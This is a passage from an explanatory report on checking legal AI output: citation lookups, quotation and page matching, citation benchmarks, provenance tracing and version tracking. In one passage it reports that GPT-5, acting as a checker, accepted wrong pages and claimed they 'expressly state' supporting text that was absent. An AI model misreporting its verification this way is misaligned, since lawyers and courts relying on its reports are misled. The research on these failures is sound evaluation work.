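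The service skips statutes, law journal articles and short forms such as "id.", which points back to an earlier citation. It also matches only the numbers, so it finds a case even if the answer gives the wrong name. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the numbers lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Comparing the names would catch this, but a strict comparison causes false alarms. In a trial described in LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a checker built on CourtListener caught the invented citations but also rejected real ones because the brief had abbreviated the case names.

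A "not found" result is limited evidence that a citation is fabricated, because real citations can also be missing from a database. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because they had only a Westlaw or Lexis number. The researchers also had eight successive ChatGPT models draft court documents from the same 92 prompts, and counted the citations that matched no case or had the wrong case name. The share of such citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

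At the GPT-5.1 rate, 66 of every 1,000 citations would be false and 934 genuine. If CourtListener lacks 10% of the genuine ones, the lookup will fail for about 93 of them, more than the 66 false ones. So someone has to check each failure in another database before calling the case invented. AI checkers vary in how well they do this. Given 132 genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66%, while GPT-5, which often searched elsewhere, wrongly flagged 25%.

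The gap is partly an American problem. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that many US opinions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, "or sometimes not even there". Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could describe checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".

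### Matching the quotation and the page

A text search of the opinion will show whether a quotation is in it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a sentence, about a "nondelegable" duty to supervise, that appears nowhere in the opinion. Looking up the citation would not have caught this error. The search needs to allow for small differences in punctuation and spelling, because lawyers alter quotations slightly to fit their sentences.

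Checking the page number in a citation can be hard because official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free copies of opinions may lack them. When Liu and colleagues had AI agents check citations using CourtListener and the web, about 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from the old appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models. They tested the agents on 390 of these 1,300 items, allowing up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table gives the share of errors found by two of the agents, GPT-5 in a system the researchers built and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

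| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated content | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but raised many more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude Code. A larger share of the flags would be false in a careful lawyer's draft, where errors are rarer than in this test.

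Some of the alarms were correct, though. The agents found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made, such as citing volume 624 instead of 642. Anyone who evaluates these agents using human-written briefs as the answer key will therefore mark some correct alarms as wrong.

### Reading the source against the claim

An AI answer can cite a real source and quote it accurately, yet reverse its meaning. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI-written report on Chinese law. The report cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property agreement and stated that the court had treated one clause as a gift contract. The court had actually rejected that argument, which one of the parties had made.

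An AI answer can describe a source fairly and still cite it for a claim it doesn't support. Another AI report stated that a donor who gives away a house in a divorce agreement can't use the ordinary right to revoke a gift. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which lets donors revoke a gift before the property changes hands, with exceptions for certain gifts such as notarised ones. The article is real, but it contains no exception for divorce, so on its own it suggests that the donor can revoke the gift.

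People find these errors by reading, but AI models find them less reliably. Verma corrupted real citations from court opinions and legal briefs by substituting a case from an unrelated document, substituting another case cited nearby, or keeping the right case but changing the page. Verma then gave fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each passage with the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and asked whether the cited text supported the claim.

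The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases cited nearby, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They had the text of the page, so missing page numbers can't explain the lower rates. They tended to accept a wrong page if it discussed the right topic.

In one example, a passage quoted a securities case for the point that courts must analyse statements in context. The substituted page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted it and supplied a supporting sentence that wasn't on the page. GPT-5 gave a similar explanation for about two-thirds of the errors it missed, claiming that the page "expressly states" something it doesn't contain. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably be reassured. When the missed error involved a quotation, the quoted words were absent from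 the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors.

Verma then told the models to check for the quoted words and to ignore mere similarity of topic. They caught more wrong pages but also rejected more sound citations. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, if five of a document's 50 citations pointed to the wrong page, Claude Opus 4.6 with the original instructions would catch about two of the five and flag two sound citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the stricter instructions would catch three or four and flag six sound ones. GPT-4o with the stricter instructions would catch four but flag 22 sound ones, so many that using it would save the lawyer little reading.

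All of these models now have successors, which may do better. The test is also narrower than a lawyer's job, since it covers only whether a page supports a statement, and its corrupted citations are artificial. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the bad citations that the models seemed to miss may actually support the claim.

### Checking that it is still good law

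Recent research on AI-written briefs found that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside. Commercial citators have tracked how later courts treat cases for decades, but they require a paid subscription. CourtListener is free but doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Hicks describes a free citator that Free Law Project is building and testing against examples labelled by more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

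No citator answers the whole question. As with the abortion answer described earlier, a case can have a clean record while the rule taken from it is dead. Someone also has to decide whether the source binds the court in question, and whether the law in force today is the law that governs the events in dispute. (Version histories, which help with the date, belong to the next section.)

### Scoring a whole report

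Li and colleagues combined several of these checks into a benchmark for long research reports on Chinese law. They started with 13,622 legal research documents, kept the 72 with at least one case citation and five references to statutes or similar rules, and turned each into a task. The system being tested receives a question and an outline of subtopics, then writes a report.

The benchmark gives each report three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage measures how fully the report discusses the points implied by the outline. Support measures how much legal authority it provides, whether or not that authority is reliable. Trust measures the reliability of the citations. For each citation, a program or a language model judges existence (E), fidelity to the source (F) and applicability to the claim (A), and the benchmark multiplies the three values:

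Trust = average of (E × F × A) over all the citations

Final score = (Coverage + Support) × Trust

The final score runs from 0 to 2. Because the scores for each check are multiplied, a citation that completely fails any one check gets zero, and a citation that half-fails two checks gets a quarter.

Suppose a short report contains four citations. The values below come from the benchmark's own scoring rules.

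| Citation | E | F | A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute in force, described with a minor omission, supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expired statute, described accurately, supports the claim | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Real judgment, key content missing, stretched too far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Regulation that doesn't exist | 0 | 1 (not judged) | 1 (not judged) | 0 |

Trust is 1.75 / 4, or 0.44. Suppose the outline implies three points and the report's discussion of them scores 3, 2 and 1 out of 3. Coverage is then 6/9, or 0.67.

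Support is the average of two parts. The first rates the authority offered for each point, and scores of 2, 2 and 1 out of 3 give 0.56. The second counts the authorities under each subtopic. If the first subtopic has the two statutes and the judgment, it gets full marks, and if the second has only the invented regulation, it gets a third. The second part therefore averages 0.67, so Support is 0.61. The final score is (0.67 + 0.61) × 0.44, or 0.56.

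The invented regulation helped the report's Support score, but it hurt Trust more. Deleting it would raise the final score to 0.66, and deleting every citation would raise the score to 0.67, as long as the discussion still covered the same points. Support would fall to zero, but a report with no citations gets full Trust under the benchmark.

Li and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because they define Trust as the reliability of the citations a report includes. They rely on Coverage and Support to penalise reports that cite too little. The results suggest this penalty is too weak.

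| System | Coverage | Support | Trust | Final | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli deep research | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5, no search | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, no search | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek, no search | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| Deli legal assistant | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 7.9 |
| Qwen deep research | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 19.2 |
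| Farui | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

GPT-5 came second with fewer than three citations per report, which few lawyers would accept as legal research. With the same coverage and no citations at all, it would have scored 0.95, still ahead of two systems that searched for sources. (The top few final scores are too close to rank, since the 95% intervals for Deli's deep research system and GPT-5 almost coincide.)

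Farui, Alibaba's legal assistant, had the highest Trust score and by far the lowest Coverage. Its Trust score is misleading because Trust averages citations within each report before averaging across reports, so a report with one good citation counts as much as one with 30 bad ones. Averaged over all 360 of Farui's citations, its existence score was only 0.66, the worst of any system for statutes. Its bad citations must have been concentrated in a handful of reports. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of citations and the average per citation alongside any such score.

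### What search and revision changed

Li and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, with different search tools. Adding case search to statute search raised Support from 0.34 to 0.49 but lowered Trust from 0.80 to 0.74. The number of case citations rose from 2 to 146 across the 72 reports, and about a fifth of those cases couldn't be matched to a real judgment. The final score still rose, from 0.97 to 1.03, so the extra evidence outweighed the extra errors under the benchmark's scoring, though a lawyer who has to check every citation might weigh them differently.

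Next, a language model revised the reports using the results of the checks. Trust rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when the model received only the existence results, and to 0.89 when it received all three kinds of feedback. This is good evidence that checking only for fake sources misses many fixable errors.

However, part of the improvement came from cutting citations. Full feedback reduced the case citations from 146 to 74, and Support fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The same checking method supplied the feedback and scored the revised reports, so an independent lawyer might have found a smaller gain.

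The accuracy of the automated checks therefore matters. An expert audited 837 of the judgments but did not correct the final scores. The table shows how often the expert and the automated system chose the same label, along with kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance explained in the previous section.

| Judgment | Number | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute exists | 257 | 99% | 0.84 |
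| Statute fairly described | 137 | 88% | 0.84 |
| Statute supports the claim | 204 | 86% | 0.80 |
| Case exists | 107 | 87% | 0.73 |
| Case fairly described | 65 | 88% | 0.80 |
| Case supports the claim | 67 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Average | 837 in all | 90% | 0.82 |

Some labels have the same value, and agreement on values averaged 94%, with a kappa of 0.87. Surprisingly, the system agreed with the expert less often on whether a case exists than on whether it supports the claim. Even the simplest check, whether a case exists, depends on the database's coverage and on matching untidy references to it.

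The expert in the audit had also led the work of refining the rules. A second expert, less involved in the project, labelled the statute judgments independently. On whether the report described a statute fairly, the two experts chose the same label 80% of the time, less often than the first expert and the automated system did. Li and colleagues accordingly treat the audit as evidence that the system follows their protocol, and don't claim that it shows the judgments are legally right. (Errors by LLM judges in general come up under automated scoring.)

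Evaluating all 72 reports costs about 10 yuan and takes about two hours, so a developer could run the benchmark after every change to a product. The benchmark would need more work for American law, because it checks whether a statute is in force but gives a case full marks for existing, even if a later court has rejected it. It also scores only the citations a report contains, so a misleading omission affects Trust only if it distorts how a cited source is described or used.

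### Legal warrant and missing authority

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes grading claims by their legal warrant, an approach that deals directly with omissions. It defines warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. The authority warrants the claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the relevant date and has the status the answer gives it.

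The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An assistant answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists, is on topic, and sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. But the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

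A checker who reads only the cited rule could easily approve this answer. Reading the missing provision would reveal the error, which can be fixed by limiting the claim to cases between private parties. If the person had lost to a private company, the same sentence and citation would have been fine. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest building tests from such pairs, in which changing one fact changes the right answer.

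To grade an answer, a reviewer first extracts the consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does. Each claim then gets a label for its authority:

- direct support, or support through a stated legal inference
- partial support, when the source backs only a narrower claim
- contradiction, or silence on the point
- out of scope, because of the place, date or stage of the case
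- unsettled, when valid authorities conflict or none controls

The reviewer also weights claims by the harm an error could do. The paper doesn't specify the weights. If a low-risk claim counts 1 and a deadline counts 5, an answer with four correct background statements and one wrong deadline has an error rate of 5/9, or 56%. Without weights, it would be 20%.

A separate score measures whether the assistant chose the right kind of response, which could be to answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, give a warning, correct a mistake in the question or decline. This score closes the loophole in LegalCiteTrust. An assistant that replies "consult a lawyer" makes no unwarranted claim, but it fails this part of the evaluation because it could have explained the two deadlines.

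Taranukhin and Shwartz answer five objections. One is that existing legal benchmarks already test citations. They reply that those benchmarks cover parts of warrant, such as whether a statute is relevant or a sentence matches its source, and that the 30-day answer could do well on both. Another objection is that retrieval solves the problem. They reply that a model may write something the retrieved text doesn't support, as the tests of commercial tools showed.

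A third objection is that lawyers disagree too much for the labels to be reproducible. The paper proposes recording the disagreement. An assistant should get credit for reporting that courts are split, and it may argue for changing the law if it describes the current law accurately and doesn't hide contrary authority. This works for open disputes between courts, but it helps less when two reviewers disagree about whether a source gives partial or inferential support, which the paper identifies as a likely weak spot.

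The expert time required is a more serious problem. The paper estimates 30 to 60 minutes per question, or 125 to 250 hours for a first benchmark of 250 questions, and warns that hard questions could take longer. Most of the extra value comes from a lawyer having already found the authorities that matter. This is practical for a fixed set of test questions, because the lawyer does the research once and can reuse it for every product. In daily practice, each question is new, so a lawyer would have to do the research each time.

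The last objection is that the evidence is thin, and the authors concede it. They wrote six questions and three answers to each, for a total of 18 answers and 42 pairs of claims and authorities. No AI system produced any of the answers, and the authors report no second set of labels to measure agreement. They also designed the faulty answers to cite real sources on the right topic, so the pilot was bound to contain answers that pass the simple checks and fail on warrant. The pilot shows that the labels can be applied, but it does not measure how often real products make these errors.

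They propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 questions, answers from several public systems, and two annotators. They accept that the case for the extra work would be weaker if the warrant labels rarely changed which system looked better or what seemed to have gone wrong.

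## Tracing each claim to the text it came from

A citation can pass all of these checks even if the claim didn't come from the cited text. Suppose a language model learned in training that a certain appeal is due within 30 days, and writes this in its answer. The software then searches for a passage about a 30-day deadline and attaches the best match. The link works and the passage supports the sentence, but the model didn't use the passage to write the sentence.

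A lawyer who opens the passage and confirms that it is current, binding law can rely on the claim regardless of where the claim came from. The claim's origin matters more when the passage doesn't quite fit the case, or when someone wants to know why a tool made a mistake. A search for text that agrees with a finished sentence is unlikely to find text that contradicts it. In the Veterans Affairs example, such a search would probably find the 30-day rule and miss the 60-day one.

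### How citations come apart from claims

Citations can also fail to match claims even when the model writes from retrieved passages. The model usually receives several passages at once and combines them into a few paragraphs. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* points out that this process doesn't keep track of which passage supports which statement, so developers have to build in that tracking. Methods for explaining a model's behaviour may show why it produced a sentence, but not which statute or ruling gives the sentence legal force.

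Westlaw's tool repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues inferred from the finished answers alone that the tool may have added its citations after writing the text. But the answers would look the same if the model had instead learned the old rules in training and the system had never retrieved the overruled cases.

A list of the documents the system retrieved would help settle the question. If the overruled case is on the list, the system probably used it and left out the citation, and the developer should make the system drop the claim along with the citation. If the case isn't on the list, the problem is more likely what the model writes from memory.

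### What to record for a later audit

Lawyers can also be wrong about what a tool has done. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that a former homeowner's lawyers found AI hallucinations in State Farm's filings. State Farm's attorney Jacquelene Robinson said she had used Irys, an AI tool made for legal work, and had failed to verify some of the citations, according to *Incident 1658* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Her firm apologised and filed corrected versions.

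In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a commentary on the case, Brinsa reports that Robinson said she had mistakenly believed that Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Her review found seven nonexistent citations across eight filings, along with wrong case names and quotations that weren't in the opinions. According to Brinsa, Irys's current documentation describes a case search that runs on CourtListener and a separate citation checker, and states that users don't need a Westlaw subscription. The documentation doesn't establish which features Robinson had or used.

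A Los Angeles judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that one cent more would have required a notice to the State Bar of California.

A record that named the database and listed the checks the tool had run could have corrected Robinson's belief before she filed anything. An auditor reviewing an answer months later needs a more detailed record.

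| What to record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question as typed, and as the system rewrote it | Whether the tool answered the question the lawyer asked |
| The tool, its version and settings, and the date | Whether running the question again would test the same product |
| The databases searched and the checks run | Whether the tool did what the lawyer assumed |
| All the documents retrieved, including those the answer doesn't cite | Whether the tool found an important case and left it out |
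| The passages given to the model, and the citation attached to each claim | Whether the model had the supporting text when it wrote |
| The version of each source, with its dates | Whether the text was law at the time of the events in dispute |
| The original answer and all later edits, with the name of each editor | Whether an error came from the tool or from a person |

A link to a statute's current page doesn't identify the version an answer relied on, because the text on that page will change with the next amendment. A single date may not be enough either. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* distinguishes the date when an official system recorded a law from the date when the law was in force. The two differ when a statute takes effect months after publication or applies retroactively.

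The record is also useful only if people outside the vendor can see it. Even complete logs don't help a lawyer check an answer if only the vendor can open them.

Even a complete record shows only which passages the model received, not which of them shaped a claim. If the system supplied 20 passages, the claim could have come from any of them or from what the model learned in training.

### Finding the sentences that reproduce an answer

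To narrow the possibilities further, an evaluator can give the model a few sentences at a time and see when it produces the same answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) used this idea in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* to test two common ways of finding an answer's source. One takes the sentences most similar to the question, as a retrieval system would. The other asks a model to list the lines that support the answer.

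The researchers took 500 pairs of questions and documents from each of five collections. They put each question to GPT-4o again with only the selected text, and counted how often the answer agreed with the one from the full document.

| Documents | Most similar 10% of the text | Lines named by GPT-4o mini | Lines named by GPT-4o | Lines named by Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 78% | 62% | 65% | 41% |
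| Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | 69% | 68% | 77% | 37% |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 55% | 65% | 79% | 61% |
| Legal contracts | 62% | 59% | 71% | 55% |
| Biomedical research | 49% | 71% | 76% | 68% |

A citation is faithful if it identifies the text an answer actually rests on. If an answer about a contract rests on the lines the model names, those lines alone should be enough to reproduce it, so checking whether they are comes close to testing faithfulness. In 29% of the contract questions, GPT-4o's lines weren't enough.

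The test can be wrong in two ways. The named lines may be part of the basis for an answer but not be enough to reproduce it without a definition from another page. They may also reproduce an answer that the model originally took from somewhere else. The percentages come from older models working on single documents, so they don't carry over to current legal research assistants.

Lin and colleagues then built BLIP, a system that searches until it finds an excerpt that passes the test. They call such an excerpt a verifiable provenance. Let T be the full text, Q the question, L the language model and A its answer, so that L(T, Q) = A. The excerpt P consists of sentences from T in their original order.

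- P is a **verifiable provenance** if L(P, Q) is equivalent to A. The same model, given the same question and only the excerpt, gives the same answer.
- P is a **minimal provenance** if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

The excerpt must be minimal because otherwise the whole document would qualify. For answers such as "yes" or a postcode, the system can check for an exact match. For longer answers, another model checks whether the two texts mean the same thing. The models tested did this with about 94% accuracy on pairs of sentences.

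Trying every possible excerpt is impractical, because even 20 sentences can form more than a million combinations. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text is also slow and expensive. On scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP therefore works in two phases.

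The first phase, pruning, quickly finds a short excerpt. BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer together. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, BLIP switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible lengths.

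In the second phase, refinement, BLIP works backwards from the end of the excerpt, deleting sentences one at a time or in growing batches and restoring any whose removal changes the answer. It repeats this until a full pass removes nothing.

Suppose an invented housing law has five sentences:

1. This law applies to rented homes.
2. A tenant may appeal an eviction order to the county court.
3. The tenant must file the appeal within 10 days of the order.
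4. A tenant of two years or more has twice as long.
5. The court may charge a filing fee.

A user asks how long a tenant of three years has to appeal, and the model correctly answers "20 days". The text is short enough for each sentence to be its own block. Suppose the similarity ranking is 3, 2, 4, 5, 1.

| Phase | Sentences given to the model | Answer | What BLIP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 3 | 10 days | Adds the next sentence |
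| Pruning | 2, 3 | 10 days | Adds the next sentence |
| Pruning | 2, 3, 4 | 20 days | Stops pruning |
| Refinement | 2, 3 | 10 days | Restores sentence 4 |
| Refinement | 2, 4 | Can't tell | Restores sentence 3 |
| Refinement | 3, 4 | 20 days | Drops sentence 2 |

On another pass, neither remaining sentence can be removed, so sentences 3 and 4 are a minimal provenance. A reader can find the ordinary deadline and the rule that doubles it in those two sentences, without reading the rest.

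BLIP's excerpts always reproduce the answer because the search continues until they do, so their size and cost are more informative. For the contracts, the excerpts averaged 2.8% of the text, and finding them took about 10 seconds and cost 1.4 times as much as answering the question.

Lin and colleagues also estimate how much a person would have to read, assuming that the reader turns to the whole document if an excerpt fails to reproduce the answer. For the contracts, the estimate is 3% of the document with BLIP, 31% with the lines GPT-4o named, and 48% with the most similar 10% of the text. The estimate measures the amount of text rather than reading time. It also assumes that a reader can stop after a successful excerpt, which is risky in law.

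In a user study, eight people checked answers about police reports, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document, sometimes with BLIP's excerpt, sometimes with a retrieved one and sometimes with neither. On average, they rated BLIP's excerpts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in supporting the answer, compared with 3.1 for the retrieved ones. They considered BLIP's excerpts complete and free of extra material 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the retrieved ones.

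One participant complained that the retrieved text looked "more like a search result than provenance". People without a useful excerpt often searched by keyword instead and skimmed about 18 matches on average. BLIP's excerpts were sometimes too terse to be clear. One listed a man as the "involved officer" in a police report but left unclear whether he had used force.

The scores for the legal document were even better, at 5 out of 5, but they come from eight people and a single document. The study also measured how useful people found the excerpts, not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. (User ratings in general come up in a later section.)

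### Why a reproduced answer can still be wrong

BLIP looks for the basis of whatever answer the model gave, including a wrong one. In the housing example, the model might overlook the rule for long-standing tenants and answer "10 days". BLIP then gives the model sentence 3 alone, gets "10 days" again and stops. The user sees one clear sentence stating the wrong number, but not the sentence that would expose the mistake.

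Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish a verifiable provenance, which leads the model to its answer, from a true provenance, which would lead a person to the same answer. By their definition, a wrong answer has no true provenance.

How much an excerpt helps therefore depends on the kind of error. When Westlaw's tool misstated *Robers v. United States*, a careful lawyer would have caught the mistake by reading the relevant passage. An excerpt helps much less when the tool has missed an exception or a later case, because BLIP is unlikely to include text that the model didn't use.

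The right answer can also come from the wrong text. In the paper's example, a user asks when a scientific article appeared, and one excerpt that gives the correct year is a reference-list entry for a different article. BLIP can look for several separate excerpts so a person can reject a bad one and check the next. Looking for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 times the cost of answering the question to about 1.8 times.

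Legal exceptions make this problem harder. Suppose a sixth sentence in the housing law puts tenants who owe rent back on the 10-day deadline. "10 days" is then the correct answer for a tenant of three years who owes rent, and sentence 3 alone is enough to produce that answer. But a lawyer couldn't confirm it from that excerpt, which leaves out both the exception and the exception to it.

This happens because adding one sentence can change the answer and adding another can change it back. Lin and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by adding other sentences from the document to minimal excerpts. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same 88% to 94% of the time. But those questions were about scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, and the rate may well be lower for statutes full of exceptions.

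Excerpts are also a poor way to check negative answers. If a user asks whether a statute exempts charities and the model answers "no", it could easily give the same answer after seeing only a few irrelevant sentences. To confirm the answer, a lawyer would have to check the entire statute, and perhaps other laws too. The paper warns that minimal excerpts are less useful for questions involving negation or calculation. For example, the average of the numbers 1 to 5 is 3, so a model shown only the number 3 could give the right answer, but that excerpt wouldn't show where the answer came from.

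A model may also answer a legal question from memory. If asked who wrote a famous opinion, it may give the right name whatever text it receives, so almost any excerpt would pass as the source. An evaluator can check for this by asking the question without any documents. If the model gives the same answer, then repeating that answer when given an excerpt is no evidence that it used the excerpt.

Researchers tested BLIP on two sets of 100 questions about tables, for which they knew the exact rows behind each answer. BLIP's excerpts always included those rows, and for at least 96% of the questions in each set they included nothing else. Retrieving the same number of rows by similarity found exactly the right ones only 32% to 68% of the time. Unlike these table questions, a legal conclusion may not have a definite set of sources, because lawyers can disagree about which passages it needs.

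Most subscribers to legal research products can't run this kind of test. BLIP works with any language model, but the tester must control which sentences the model receives, and commercial assistants select the passages automatically. A vendor could run the test, as could a firm that has built its own system. They would need to test each claim in a long answer separately, since an excerpt that reproduces a whole memo doesn't show which sentence supports which claim. BLIP also covers only a single call to a model, whereas some assistants rewrite the question, search several times and draft in stages.

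### Following a claim through amendments and rulings

Finding the right sentence doesn't establish that it was law on the relevant date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, by Hudson de Martim of Brazil's Federal Senate, proposes five tests of whether a system can trace its legal content to the official acts it came from.

The paper's examples come from Brazil's constitution, which legislators have amended much as they would a statute. Article 6 lists social rights. The original 1988 text didn't include housing, which Amendment 26 added in 2000, so a user who asks whether the constitution listed a right to housing in 1999 should get the answer "no". The table applies the five tests to Article 6.

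| Test | What the system must be able to provide | Example from Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | The official act that produced the wording or interpretation | Amendment 26 of 2000 added housing |
| Full history | Every relevant act, in order, from enactment to the version in question | For the current text, the 1988 original, then housing (2000), food (2010), transport (2015) and basic income (2021) |
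| Text and interpretation | Changes in wording alongside changes in how courts read it | The amendments, plus any binding rulings on the article |
| Support for each claim | A path from each important claim to the provision, version, interpretation and official act behind it | "The constitution didn't list housing in 1999" leads to the text before Amendment 26 |
| A chain others can check | Stable identifiers, dates and authorities, and the links between them | Another person can find each amendment in the official record and rebuild the same sequence |

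The 1999 question is hard for ordinary retrieval because successive versions of Article 6 share most of their words. Their embeddings are almost the same, so similarity gives the system little basis for choosing the version in force on a given date. Even with a database of original laws and amendments, the system has to apply the changes in sequence to rebuild an earlier version, because amendments typically contain only the new wording. De Martim argues that it should do this by fixed rules rather than have a language model piece the history together.

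Courts can change the meaning of a provision without changing its words, so comparing versions isn't always enough. The wording of the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has stayed the same since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that this wording didn't prevent a prison sentence from starting after a defendant lost on appeal, even if further appeals were possible. The court reversed that position in 2009, returned to it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. In 2024 it relied on a different clause to allow immediate imprisonment after jury verdicts.

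A tool could quote the presumption of innocence accurately and still describe the law as it stood in the wrong year. The test that covers both text and interpretation is meant to catch this. It would also have helped with the American abortion question discussed earlier, where the history of the undue burden test should have included the overruling of *Casey* in *Dobbs*.

Some changes in the law don't have a clear official act behind them. For example, a new statute may conflict with an old one without expressly repealing it, and lawyers may disagree about whether the old rule survives. De Martim argues that a system should then rely on an authoritative decision recognising the change or flag the question for a lawyer. The framework covers constitutions and statutes more fully than case law, which De Martim leaves largely to future research.

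According to the paper, a system that can't identify the act behind a provision fails at the most basic level. A system that passes all five tests can still give a wrong answer, because the tests examine the legal database and what the system can retrieve from it. The language model can misstate a provision even when the record of that provision's history is perfect.

The paper doesn't report how any commercial product performs on the tests. A firm could start with ten provisions whose amendment dates it knows and ask a product about the law just before and just after each change. For every answer, it could also ask which act made the change and look that act up in the official record.

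## Scoring answers automatically, and what the scores miss

As calculated earlier, experts would have to grade about 1,350 answers to estimate a 17% error rate to within 2 percentage points, and they would have to repeat this whenever the vendor changed the product. Automated scoring makes it practical to repeat such a large test. It usually relies on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. The judge makes mistakes too, and you can't see them in the final score.

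### From an answer to a score

Most automated methods split an answer into claims. A language model then compares each claim with a reference answer or the passages the system retrieved. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or neither, and a program counts the labels.

The invented housing law from the previous section gives tenants 10 days to appeal an eviction order, or 20 days if they have been tenants for two years or more, and lets the court charge a filing fee. Suppose a tool tells a tenant of three years: "You can appeal to the county court within 10 days. The filing fee is $50."

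| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal goes to the county court | Supported | The law says so |
| The tenant has 10 days | Contradicted | This tenant has 20 days |
| The fee is $50 | Neither | The law mentions a fee but no amount |

The evaluator would count two of the three claims as bad if every unsupported claim counts, but only one if a claim must contradict the text. Either way, the answer as a whole contains an error. The result also depends on the comparison text. If that text included only the sentence with the ordinary deadline, the judge would probably label the second claim "supported".

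### One set of answers, several scores

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, apply this method to 317 questions. Of these, 149 are about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 about Luxembourg's Civil Code, in French. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers from the legal texts, and a legal expert checked them.

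The ClaimRAG-LAW benchmark compares eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 ranks them by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. None of the systems is a commercial product, and the language models are no longer current.

The table shows where there was support for the claims in GPT-5's answers about the GDPR when the system searched with BM25. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer.

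| Support for the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The reference answer | 49.6% |
| A relevant retrieved passage, but not the reference answer | 47.5% |
| Only an irrelevant retrieved passage | 1.4% |
| None of these | 1.5% |

An evaluator could report from the same answers that half the claims are right or that only 1.5% are hallucinated. Das and colleagues count the second row as errors, and suggest that models misread or overgeneralise relevant passages. That may explain some of these claims, but a true detail that the reference answer leaves out would also be counted in that row, and GPT-5 made almost 18 claims per answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the claims in the second row a lawyer would call wrong.

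*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports a claim-level rate that matches the last row of the table. It also gives an answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one such claim.

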